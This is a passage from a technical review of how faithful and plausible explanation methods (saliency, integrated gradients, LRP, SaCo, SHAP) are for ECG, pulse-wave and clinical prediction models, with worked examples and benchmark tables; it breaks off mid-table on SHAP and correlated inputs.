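In the six chest leads, LRP and integrated gradients had the highest spatial specificity, followed by saliency. In the six limb leads, saliency had the highest, and its results also varied less between recordings. Grad-CAM could hardly have done well on this measure because it uses only the activations of the last layer, and one-dimensional convolutional networks normally combine all the leads in the first layer.

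The temporal results are less clear because the paper describes them in two ways. In the text, Wagner and colleagues require the curve to be highest around the wave that the network predicts, and they report that only saliency does this in all six experiments. Integrated gradients and LRP gave the R peak the largest share even when the target was the P or T wave, and Grad-CAM did something similar. But in the caption under the curves, they write that all the methods attribute more to the QRS complex than to the target wave, and that this casts doubt on the methods' validity. Both statements could be true if saliency's curve peaks at the right wave while the QRS complex receives more attribution in total. It is safer to conclude that saliency did better than the other three methods but may still share some of their bias.

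The two experiments on R-peak height also provide little evidence about this bias, because a method that always highlights the tallest wave would pass them. The evidence comes from the four experiments on P and T waves.

### Does an unexpected map have to be unfaithful?

Wagner and colleagues conclude that the results call into question earlier ECG studies that used the methods which failed. The argument behind such a test has four steps:

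1. The target is the height of one wave in one lead.
2. A network that predicts this height accurately must be using that wave.
3. A faithful map gives its highest scores to whatever the network uses.
4. A map with its highest scores elsewhere is therefore unfaithful.

The first step is true by definition, but the second can fail because the leads carry overlapping information. Only two of the six limb leads are independent, and the ECG machine calculates the other four from them. Lead III equals lead II minus lead I at every moment, so a network could predict the T-wave height in lead III perfectly by subtracting lead I from lead II, without using lead III. Its gradient would be 1 in lead II, −1 in lead I and 0 in lead III, so the saliency map would be exactly right but have a spatial specificity of zero.

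Wagner and colleagues acknowledged this problem and found higher specificity in leads that correlate less with the others. The chest lead that Hicks and colleagues used is a better target because no formula gives its value from the other leads.

The network may also need the R peak to find the T wave, which Wagner and colleagues call "not completely implausible". Suppose a simple program finds the tallest peak, the R peak, then moves 300 ms ahead to the T wave and returns the voltage there. Deleting the R peak would make the program read the voltage in the wrong place, but a small change in the peak's height would not affect the result. Gradient saliency would therefore assign all the relevance to the T wave and none to the R peak. This map would get a perfect score on the test even though it omits the program's dependence on the R peak.

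Integrated gradients with a flat baseline would give the same map for this program, because scaling the signal up from the baseline does not move its tallest peak. A program can therefore use the R peak as a landmark without the peak getting high scores. In a real network, the search for the peak is probably more gradual, and the R peak could receive some of the attribution.

Measuring a wave's height also depends on the resting voltage between waves, which is subtracted from the peak. Hicks and colleagues found that their maps for wave heights gave some importance to flat parts of the ECG, and they suspect that the network was estimating this voltage. The resting voltage is a suppressor variable. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark built on image classifiers, defines suppressor variables as inputs that have no statistical association with the target on their own but help a model remove unwanted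 signals.

Whether a suppressor should get a high score depends on the definition of importance. *XAI-TRIS* requires an important feature to be associated with the target, so it counts attributions to pure suppressors as errors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes many popular methods on similar grounds, including gradients and LRP, whose scores for a linear model reduce to its weights. But a network that computes peak minus resting level uses both numbers. A map that leaves out the resting level would suit a physiologist looking for markers of disease, though it would be unfaithful to the network.

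#### What blanking adds

Blanking can show whether the R peak matters to a particular network. In the T-wave regressor of Hicks and colleagues, removing the whole QRS complex raised the error only from 5.80 to 8.70 µV, so the predictions moved by at most 14.5 µV on average, compared with at least 333 µV when the T wave was missing. An integrated gradients map that scored the R peak highest for that network would be wrong about what drives the prediction.

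This result does not carry over directly to the networks of Wagner and colleagues. A median beat contains one T wave in nearly the same place every time, while 2.5 seconds of ECG contain several beats at arbitrary positions, so a landmark is more useful in the longer signal. Their sanity check uses only the two specificity measures. Blanking the R peaks in the same recordings would show how much of the attribution at those peaks reflects the network.

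Some of the attribution probably reflects integrated gradients' bias towards tall waves. With a flat baseline, this bias should also leave gaps in the attribution where the signal crosses zero. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) reports such gaps in gradient-based maps of a diagnostic ECG model. In two chest leads, the scores dropped around 50 ms, where the voltage approached zero, although this was in the middle of a stretch that mattered for the diagnosis. The long, low T wave also received little attribution.

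### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes an older check that doesn't require a known right answer. The researchers reasoned that a trained network's saliency map should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. They ran two tests on image classifiers. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those from the network trained on the true labels.

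When the weights were randomized, the maps from gradient saliency and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, barely changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. The hypothetical map of steep slopes in a pulse wave would fail for the same reason.

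Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of the scores by absolute size stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The map's appearance depended mostly on the shape of the input, and only the signs depended closely on what the network had learned. On an ECG, the R peak could similarly remain visible in the map after the layers were randomised.

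Both tests would work on a regressor. For example, a developer could shuffle the blood pressures among the training recordings and retrain the network. But the tests can only rule methods out. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would produce a new map whenever the weights changed, so it would pass without explaining anything.

### Planting the answer in synthetic signals

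Researchers can have more control over the answer if they make the signals themselves. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes a software package for this purpose. It builds each signal as

x = n + f

where n is a background, such as noise or a slow wave, and f is a planted feature, such as a bump, that is zero outside a known window. The package records the window and scores maps against it, for instance by the share of all attribution that falls inside. It generates data for classifiers. For a regressor, the height of the bump could serve as the target.

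Baer warns that a model may learn a shortcut instead of the planted feature. If the software rescales every signal to the same overall variance after adding the feature, a large bump leaves the background quieter than a small one does, so a model could estimate the bump's size from the background noise. The test would then count a map that highlights the background as wrong, even though the map is faithful to the model.

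#### A regression benchmark with exact scores

A window shows where the answer is, but not how large each score should be. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) introduced benchmarks that supply both for regressors. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains that they use a target which is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

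F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + Cₙ(xₙ)

The correct attribution for input i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). Suppose blood pressure is 120 + a² + 5b, with a = 3 and b = 2. Relative to a = b = 0, a contributes 9 mmHg and b contributes 10. The gradients are 6 for a and 5 for b, so gradient saliency wrongly ranks a above b. The 2021 study likewise concluded from its tests that gradients are not equivalent to attributions.

This qualifies the success of saliency on ECG waves. Wagner and colleagues tested whether the scores fall in the right place, and a gradient's scores can do so without giving the contribution in µV or mmHg. The benchmark uses a plain sum, in which inputs never interact, so it cannot test how well a method divides an effect that two features produce only together.

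#### A decoy

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built synthetic signals with known right answers to test a forecasting model, which is a regressor although its data are not physiological. Their model selects a few segments from the past 96 time steps, then forecasts the next 24 steps from those segments and from general properties of the signal, such as its average level and regular cycle. The selection is a built-in explanation because the details of the other segments cannot reach the forecast.

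In the simplest task, a short bump in the past affects the future. A second task adds a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy of the bump elsewhere in the same signal. The decoy also helps with forecasting, but only the original counts as correct. In a third task, the planted feature is a ramp. Zheng and colleagues applied post-hoc methods to the trained model and measured how well their scores separated the planted time steps from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

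| Planted feature | Occlusion | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 0.891 | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| Bump with decoy | 0.827 | 0.769 | 0.775 |
| Ramp | 0.650 | 0.602 | 0.637 |

Occlusion ranked first of the three methods in every task. The scores for the ramp are low partly because the answer key marks all 24 steps. The future depends only on the ramp's total rise, so a model can predict it without using many of those steps.

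With a weaker penalty on using information, the built-in explanation scored between 0.09 and 0.36 in the decoy task, far below chance. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model actively selecting the decoy. The explanation showed which segments the model used, but it was still close to the opposite of the planted answer. With a stronger penalty, the model mostly ignored the decoy, and the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.88. A poor match with a planted answer can therefore come from either the model or the explanation.

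#### Simulated EEG gives a different ranking

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, combined planted answers with scrambled networks. They simulated one-second, 62-channel EEG recordings and trained classifiers on three tasks, in which the classes differed mainly in the timing of a brief deflection, the frequency of a burst, or the location of the source in the brain. They then compared twelve explanation methods at five noise levels.

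DeepLIFT did best overall, closely followed by LRP and by the gradient multiplied by the input. Saliency often found the planted feature, but its maps stayed similar after the researchers randomised the weights or the labels. Grad-CAM's maps changed, and it located features on the scalp more accurately than any other method, but its maps were too coarse to show timing well.

This nearly reverses the ranking of Wagner and colleagues, who preferred saliency to LRP. The two studies used different tasks, signals and networks, any of which might explain the disagreement. For example, multiplying by the input may help when the planted feature stands out from its surroundings, as a deflection can in simulated EEG with little noise. In an ECG, the same multiplication may draw the scores away from the P and T waves because the R peak next to them is much taller. The maps also stayed similar after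 randomisation, which contradicts the result for saliency in image classifiers. This may be because the planted feature is the only structure in a simulated signal that any network can respond to, even one trained on the wrong labels.

A developer who wants to explain a blood pressure regressor therefore cannot just adopt the method that performed best in either study. The developer has to test methods on signals like the pulse wave, preferably with a network similar to the regressor.

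### Guideline regions as the answer key

For ECG diagnosis, clinical guidelines specify which part of the beat a cardiologist should inspect. *Beyond Local Inspection* uses these regions to score 13 explanation methods on four classifiers, each for a different condition. The region is the PR interval for atrioventricular block (delayed conduction from the upper to the lower chambers), the ST segment between the QRS complex and the T wave for ischaemia (poor blood supply), and the QRS complex for right and left bundle branch block.

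Coverage c is the share of positive attribution that falls in the region. Longer regions collect more by chance, so the paper compares c with the coverage r of a random map:

normalised coverage = (c − r) / (1 − r)

For ischaemia, 38.1% of a random map's attribution falls in the ST segment, compared with 4.6% for one version of LRP. That version's normalised coverage is therefore (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1), or −54%. The table gives the percentages for six of the methods. SIGN replaces the input value in the formula with +1 or −1, so a tall wave no longer gets a higher score just because it is tall.

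| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient with SIGN | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

LRP and integrated gradients look excellent on the bundle branch blocks, where the guideline region contains the tallest wave, but fail on ischaemia, where it does not. An average over the four conditions would hide this difference. The plain gradient, which is close to the method Wagner and colleagues preferred, also falls below chance on ischaemia. It is not an exact comparison, because they used the size of the gradient, while coverage counts only positive scores.

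The results also depend on the exact borders of the regions. Shifting the borders by up to 10 time steps left the ranking broadly the same, but widening the regions by 20 steps brought in part of the QRS complex, and several of the methods that follow tall waves then rose above chance.

These scores measure plausibility, as the paper stresses. A classifier for ischaemia may use anything that correlates with ischaemia in the training data, including changes outside the ST segment, so a map that highlights those changes could be faithful. Plausibility is more closely tied to faithfulness in the regression tests, because the target is the wave's height itself and little else could predict it to within 6 µV.

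The paper correctly points out that the model alone cannot explain why LRP puts 4.6% of its attribution in the ST segment while LRP with SIGN puts 63.8% there, since both methods were applied to the same classifier and recordings. But this does not show which map is faithful. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually impossible to say which of two maps is correct until someone has specified what the scores should mean.

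The paper recommends the SIGN methods for clinical use and offers its scoring as a way to audit models. Using the same guideline for both purposes would be circular. If a developer picks an explanation method because its maps match the guideline, then uses those maps to show that a model follows the guideline, the agreement may come from how the method was chosen. A method that always highlighted the ST segment would get a perfect score for ischaemia, even on a classifier that had learned to recognise a faulty electrode.

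## Testing faithfulness by altering the input

When the correct explanation is unknown, as with blood pressure estimation, developers usually rely on perturbation tests. These tests don't require a theory of what the model should use, but the altered signals may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked features with a baseline value, such as zero or the average. An insertion test starts with every feature at the baseline and restores the highest-ranked ones first. Each has a standard score:

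comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without its top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top features of x)

Suppose a regressor predicts 142 mmHg. Removing the top 30% of the features lowers the prediction to 125, so comprehensiveness is 17 mmHg. Keeping only those features gives 138, so sufficiency is 4 mmHg. Despite the name, a low sufficiency is better, because a small gap means the top features are nearly enough on their own.

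These scores come from work on classifiers, where f is the probability of the predicted class and removing evidence for that class should lower it. In a regressor, the same removal can move the prediction up or down. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) therefore use the absolute change in the prediction in *BEExAI*, a benchmark for models trained on tabular data. They also rank features by absolute attribution, so a feature that lowers the prediction by 10 mmHg ranks as high as one that raises it by 10 mmHg. When they ranked features by signed attribution on a dataset of diamonds, the sufficiency curve moved at the start, barely changed in the middle, and moved again at the end, where the features with large negative scores were.

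Scoring by the absolute change in the prediction can favor a wrong ranking when a test removes several features together. Suppose three features contribute +10, −8 and +1 mmHg. Removing the first changes the prediction by 10 mmHg, but removing the second as well reduces the change to 2. An explanation that wrongly ranked the third feature second would get a change of 11, and so a better score. The absolute change also doesn't show whether an attribution has the wrong sign.

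Different faithfulness scores can also favour different methods. The table shows some of Sithakoul and colleagues' results for a neural network on the diamond data, with the target scaled to between 0 and 1. The infidelity score adds random noise to the features and measures how much the resulting change in the prediction differs from the change implied by the attributions.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
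|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.110 | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| LIME | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.098 |

Gradient saliency ranks worst on the first two scores and best, by a tiny margin, on the third. A gradient describes how the prediction responds to small changes, which is closer to adding noise than to deleting a feature. If a developer reports only one score, the choice of score therefore partly determines which method ranks best.

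### SaCo: masking one region at a time

The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) avoids the problem of cancelling effects by masking each region separately. It takes every pair of regions and checks whether masking the one with the higher salience, or attribution, moves the prediction more. For regions i and j with salience sᵢ ≥ sⱼ,

wᵢⱼ = sᵢ − sⱼ if masking i has the larger effect, and −(sᵢ − sⱼ) if it does not

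F = Σ wᵢⱼ / Σ |wᵢⱼ|

F ranges from −1 (every pair in the wrong order) to 1 (every pair in the right order). Suppose three regions of a signal have salience 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and masking them shifts the output by 2, 3 and 1 units respectively.

| Pair | Difference in salience | Shifts in the output | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.3 | 2 and 3 (wrong order) | −0.3 |
| First and third | 0.5 | 2 and 1 (right order) | +0.5 |
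| Second and third | 0.2 | 3 and 1 (right order) | +0.2 |

The sum is 0.4 and the absolute values add up to 1, so F = 0.4. The mistake lowers F only slightly because the map's scores for the first two regions are fairly similar.

If masking the second region shifted the output by 30 units instead of 3, F would still be 0.4. SaCo tests the ranking of the regions, so it cannot confirm that masking a region with an attribution of 6 mmHg changes the output by 6 mmHg.

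### Four attention maps of a pulse estimator

Chen and Nordling adapted SaCo to regression for RhythmFormer, the transformer network that recovers the pulse wave from face video. They divided each map into eight equal-area groups ranked by salience. They then replaced one group at a time with the clip's average colour and measured the MAE between the network's predicted pulse waves before and after the replacement. Because this comparison does not use the true pulse, it avoids the confusion between influence and accuracy in the occlusion results of Resta and colleagues.

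The test recordings were 141 clips of about five seconds each, from 12 people who sat still in good light. Chen and Nordling compared four methods based on the network's attention weights, which link patches of the image to one another. Raw attention adds up the weight each patch receives. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers, and attention flow treats them as pipe capacities. Beyond Intuition combines a corrected rollout with integrated gradients. Skin coverage, the share of attribution that falls on skin, measures plausibility.

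| Method | Median SaCo | Median skin coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Attention rollout | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Attention flow | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Beyond Intuition | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Beyond Intuition comes first on both measures, but the comparison isn't quite even, because its map has 64 patches and the other methods were scored on maps with 16. The comparison also lacks a simple control, such as a map that marks the centre of every face without using the network. Such a map might score well too, since three rather different methods all score about 0.85.

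Chen and Nordling also define Beyond Intuition inconsistently. Its gradient step uses the network's loss, a measure of its error. In their June paper, this step keeps the attention links whose strengthening would increase the loss, but in their September follow-up it keeps those whose strengthening would reduce it, which makes more sense as a sign of usefulness. The June formula may be a misprint. With either formula, a user who has only the video apparently couldn't compute this map, because the training loss compares the prediction with a pulse recorded by a contact sensor.

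#### How rollout restores links that the network cut

RhythmFormer saves computation by letting each part of the video use only the 40 highest-scoring regions in each layer and setting the attention weights for all other regions to zero. Rollout should preserve those zeros, but multiplying the attention matrices across layers replaces them with nonzero values.

For each layer, rollout averages the attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information that bypasses attention, and then multiplies the layers together:

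Â = ½ I + ½ A

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Suppose two layers have the same weights. In each layer, patch 1 draws half its information from itself and half from patch 2, and patch 2 draws half from itself and half from patch 3. Patch 1 has no direct link to patch 3. After averaging with the identity matrix, the links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are each 0.25. Multiplying the two averaged matrices gives patch 1 a link to patch 3, through patch 2, of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

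In RhythmFormer, this restored every link that any layer had cut. Chen and Nordling found that the restored links held about 48% of the total weight between different patches. The median weight of a restored link was 0.0106, compared with 0.0192 for links that no layer had cut. Chen and Nordling call this leakage and say it causes the share of rollout's map that falls outside the skin.

The restored links may still be real, because information from patch 3 can reach patch 1 through patch 2. Rollout's SaCo is also no lower than that of raw attention, and Chen and Nordling likewise conclude that leakage makes the map harder to interpret spatially but not less faithful. However, rollout does not account for how much of the information is retained at each step. Beyond Intuition estimates this from the network's other weights, and that correction alone raised the median skin coverage from 0.57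 to 0.68.

### Eight recording conditions

SaCo did not correlate with heart rate error in these clips, but the errors were close to zero for most people, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, the September follow-up, used harder recordings. Its 77 participants sat still or cycled under three levels of light, read aloud, and turned their heads. Chen and Nordling trained a separate network for each of the eight conditions on 65 of the participants and tested it on the other 12. The table shows the average heart rate error in beats per minute (BPM) and the median results for Beyond Intuition.

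| Condition | Heart rate error (BPM) | Skin coverage | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, 40 lux | 6.2 | 0.180 | −0.178 |
| Sitting, 200 lux | 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.837 |
| Sitting, 700 lux | 3.9 | 0.779 | 0.708 |
| Speaking, 200 lux | 8.9 | 0.632 | 0.863 |
| Turning the head, 200 lux | 12.9 | 0.620 | 0.751 |
| Cycling, 40 lux | 18.6 | 0.369 | 0.201 |
| Cycling, 200 lux | 16.1 | 0.695 | 0.822 |
| Cycling, 700 lux | 15.1 | 0.696 | 0.724 |

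At 200 lux, the error was eight times as large for cycling as for sitting, but SaCo hardly changed. Speaking more than quadrupled the error and had the highest SaCo in the table. A reader could not tell from SaCo alone which networks could measure heart rate.

At 40 lux, Beyond Intuition's median SaCo fell to −0.178, so in a typical clip the regions it ranked highest tended to matter less than those it ranked low. Chen and Nordling infer that the network does not concentrate on the skin in dim light, but their evidence is the low skin coverage of Beyond Intuition's maps, which failed the faithfulness test. Raw attention had a median SaCo of 0.739 for the same network at 40 lux, slightly better than at 200 lux, so the failure lies at least partly in Beyond Intuition. Raw attention's skin coverage also fell, but only from 0.457 to 0.345.

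#### Comparing clips from the same person

Differences between conditions do not show whether a low SaCo could warn of a bad estimate within one condition. Chen and Nordling tested this by correlating SaCo and skin coverage with each other and with heart rate error and two measures of waveform quality. They tested these seven relationships for four explanation methods on nine sets of recordings (the eight conditions and the earlier dataset), for a total of 252 correlations.

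They calculated each correlation separately for every participant and then averaged the results. Pooling all the clips would have mixed in differences between people. Someone with an unusual face shape might have both low skin coverage and poor estimates in every clip, which would produce a correlation even if coverage did not predict which of that person's clips were bad. For people sitting at 200 lux, the pooled correlation between skin coverage and waveform quality was −0.41. Within participants, it ranged from −0.16 to +0.13, depending on the method.

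Of the 252 averaged correlations, 186 were smaller than 0.10 in absolute value and the largest was 0.32. Twenty-eight had p-values below 0.05, compared with about 13 expected by chance, so a few weak relationships may be real, but none would be much use as a warning. Despite the number of correlations, the evidence on SaCo is limited because Chen and Nordling computed it for only three of the 12 test participants in each cycling condition. All the results also come from a single type of network.

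### Why a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction

The lack of correlation is less surprising given that a perturbation test measures the difference between two predictions from the same model and doesn't use the true value. If a programming error added 30 mmHg to every output of a blood pressure regressor, each patient's prediction would be dangerously wrong. But the error would cancel out in every difference, so the deletion, insertion and SaCo scores would not change.

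A faithful explanation of a prediction is therefore no evidence that the prediction is accurate. An accurate prediction can also have an unfaithful explanation. Chen and Nordling point out that a network can estimate the pulse well from many regions at once, so that no single region matters much and the ranking of the regions is unreliable.

A faithful map can still expose a bad prediction if the reader knows which parts of the input should not affect it. Chen and Nordling mention an earlier heart rate network whose maps showed that it sometimes responded to red clothing. Clothing has no pulse, so a faithful map that highlights it is a good reason to distrust the estimate. A map that falls entirely on the skin is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because it rules out one kind of error but leaves many others, such as those from motion, poor light or a badly calibrated output.

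A clinician cannot use a high faithfulness score to judge whether to believe a model's reading of 142 mmHg. Estimating the likely error requires comparing the model's readings with measured blood pressure.

### Altered signals that the model never saw in training

The main objection to perturbation tests is that masking a signal removes information but also makes the input look abnormal. A PPG window containing a one-second flat line resembles a sensor fault, and a regressor may give an erratic output for it even if that second was unimportant. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of perturbation-based attribution and argues that it makes evaluations unreliable.

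Masking may change a prediction only because it damages the signal. The usual first control is to compare the explanation with random scores. If damage were the only cause, masking random parts should change the prediction just as much. This control is useful, but it cannot rule out an explanation that only marks the tallest waves. Flattening a QRS complex distorts an ECG more than flattening a random stretch of the same length, whether or not the model uses the complex.

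Chen and Nordling used the clip's average colour as the replacement and argue that this keeps the video within the range of the training data. The average colour is better than black, but no real training video would show a face with a uniform patch on it for five seconds.

Unfamiliar signals do not always produce erratic predictions. For example, the T-wave regressor of Hicks and colleagues apparently still measured flattened waves correctly. Nobody can assume the same of a blood pressure regressor, because a flattened pulse has no correct blood pressure to compare the prediction with.

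#### Retraining, or training with gaps

One proposed solution, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), removes the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data, then trains a new model on inputs with those gaps. But Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the new model need not use the same features as the original. Suppose two ECG leads carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. If the first lead is removed, the new network can learn to use the second and be just as accurate. The first lead would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the original network depended on it completely.

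Turbé and colleagues instead replaced random blocks of one to seven time steps with noise during training, covering up to 80% of the signal. They used the same kind of noise in the deletion test, so the altered signals resembled those the network had trained on. They compared six explanation methods on classifiers with three architectures and three datasets, one of them ECG recordings.

Shapley sampling was best or tied for best at finding the most important time steps in eight of the nine combinations. KernelSHAP, another way to approximate Shapley values, did worse than random scores in four. A likely reason is that a raw signal has too many time steps for a limited number of random sets to separate their effects. Developers who report using SHAP therefore need to say which approximation they used.

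Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the size of the attribution scores was meaningful. If a set of time steps holds 30% of the positive attribution, removing it should lower the classifier's score by a corresponding share. None of the six methods showed this proportionality, and they concluded that the attribution scores work more as a ranking. They tested only classifiers, but the result is a reason for caution with regressors, because much of the appeal of a regressor's attributions is that they are in mmHg.

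Training with gaps answers the objection well if the developer intends to use the resulting network. It doesn't help with a finished regressor, because retraining it with gaps would produce a different network. Turbé and colleagues criticized ROAR for the same reason.

#### Realistic replacements

Another approach is to replace the removed part of the signal with a plausible substitute. Menadjiev and colleagues do this for ECG classifiers with their generator of realistic signals. They scored the same explanations twice, once with these realistic replacements and once with cruder ones. On one set of ECGs, their own method scored highest with the realistic replacements (0.83), but with the cruder ones it scored 0.37 and at least one competing method scored 0.51.

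Both tests favour certain methods. Menadjiev and colleagues' method computes its scores with the same kind of generator that one test uses, so it has an advantage in that test. The other test uses cruder replacements, which favour methods that rely on them. Menadjiev and colleagues deserve credit for reporting both results, because either alone would have suggested a clear winner.

Realistic replacements can also hide what a model uses. Heartbeats in a PPG window look much alike, so a good generator would replace a missing beat with a nearly identical one. The predicted heart rate would hardly change, and the test would suggest that the beat did not matter. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a similar tendency in forecasting, where three explanation methods that use realistic or smoothed replacements tend to give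 too little credit rather than too much. The paper considers these methods the most promising approach, but still only partly reliable.

### Benchmarks on hospital records

The largest recent comparison on clinical data uses patient records instead of raw signals. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital data. The networks predicted death, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) and length of stay. All three were classification tasks, although a regression model could have predicted length of stay in days.

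Fan and colleagues used six methods to explain about 1,000 samples per task and multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency to get a single score. Chefer, which weights attention by its gradients, works only on networks with attention, so they tested it on six of the nine combinations of network and task. GIM is a gradient method designed for language models.

| Method | Beat random scores | Beat integrated gradients |
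|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | n/a |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Three of the six methods sometimes did worse than random scores, which is a reason not to choose an explanation method out of habit. DeepLIFT did worse than random scores only on networks with attention, but it did best overall on the simulated EEG of Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal. KernelSHAP always beat random scores here, unlike in the tests by Turbé and colleagues. Because results differ this much between studies, it is risky to assume that a ranking of methods will hold for a blood pressure regressor.

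Fan and colleagues advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for deep clinical models, partly because of the computation time. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with KernelSHAP. This is a serious obstacle to auditing the whole dataset, but even KernelSHAP would take only about eight seconds per patient, which a doctor could easily wait for. The stronger argument against the two methods is that integrated gradients was faster and usually more faithful. Chefer was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

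Plain attention maps can be unfaithful despite Chefer's success. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) measured comprehensiveness on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same collection, averaged over deletions of 10% to 50% of the input. Plain attention scored 0.008, barely above the 0.006 of random scores, while integrated gradients scored 0.057. Plain attention did much better in RhythmFormer, with a SaCo of 0.85, but that test involved ranking eight large areas of a face, which is far easier than picking out individual entries in a patient's record.

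### When the test works better for some predictions than others

An average score can also hide differences between groups of patients. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) compared five explanation methods on four classification datasets and found that deleting the top-ranked time steps could work well for one class and poorly for another. The replacement values that gave the best average results often also gave the largest differences between classes.

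To find out why, Baer, Grau and colleagues planted known features in synthetic signals (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, 2025). The two classes had the same kind of feature, such as a bump or a sine wave, but it was taller or longer in one. One score measured how well each map located the planted feature. A second compared the damage from deleting the highest-ranked time steps first with the damage from deleting the lowest-ranked first.

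The class with better localisation scores usually had worse deletion scores. In seven of eight datasets, maps located the feature better in the class where it was taller or longer, but in six of the eight, deletion scores were better in the other class. For individual signals, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. In one case, integrated gradients located a bump slightly better in the class with tall bumps, but its deletion score was about zero there and 0.71 in the class with small bumps.

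Baer and colleagues conclude that a deletion test is a poor substitute for checking whether a map highlights the right feature. The deletion test could still be right about faithfulness, because a network may use only the edge of a bump, and a faithful map would then leave out most of the planted window. But there is no obvious reason for faithfulness to differ so much between small and tall bumps, so some of the disagreement between the two checks probably comes from the deletions.

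A similar effect could arise in a regressor, across the range of its predictions rather than between classes. Suppose masking enough of any pulse makes a blood pressure regressor fall back to about 120 mmHg. Masking would then lower a prediction of 170 by about 50 mmHg, but a prediction of 122 by only about 2. Equally good maps would get very different deletion scores, and the average would depend on how many hypertensive patients were in the test set. Developers could check for this by reporting scores separately for low, normal and high predictions, and by repeating the test with several kinds of replacement.

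## Correlated inputs and the difference between model behaviour and physiology

The inputs of a clinical regressor often rise and fall together, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributed to a prediction. For example, people with type 1 diabetes usually take a dose of injected insulin (a bolus) with each meal, in proportion to the carbohydrate they eat. Carbohydrate raises glucose and insulin lowers it, but the two mostly appear together in the records, so a glucose forecasting model can learn their combined effect without learning either one separately. This problem affects many models, because past glucose, carbohydrate and bolus insulin are the most common set of inputs (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*).

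Suppose a patient always takes exactly 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate. Two invented linear models forecast how far glucose will be above its average, in mg/dL, from how far carbohydrate and insulin are above theirs:

model 1 = 4 × carbohydrate (g) − 35 × insulin (units)

model 2 = 5 × insulin (units)

For a meal that is 60 g and 6 units above average, both models predict +30 (240 − 210 in model 1). They agree on every meal in the patient's records, so no accuracy test on those records can distinguish them. But if the patient takes 2 extra units of insulin without food, model 1 predicts −70 and model 2 predicts +10, so a patient who relied on model 2 to correct a high reading would conclude that insulin raises it further.

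SHAP can expose the difference or hide it, depending on how it fills in missing inputs. Marginal (or interventional) SHAP takes the missing values from the background data, regardless of the inputs that are present. Conditional (or observational) SHAP takes values that normally accompany the inputs that are present. For example, if the meal is present and 60 g above average but insulin is missing, it fills in 6 extra units of insulin. Both then apply the same Shapley formula.

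| Model | SHAP version | Carbohydrate (mg/dL) | Insulin (mg/dL) |
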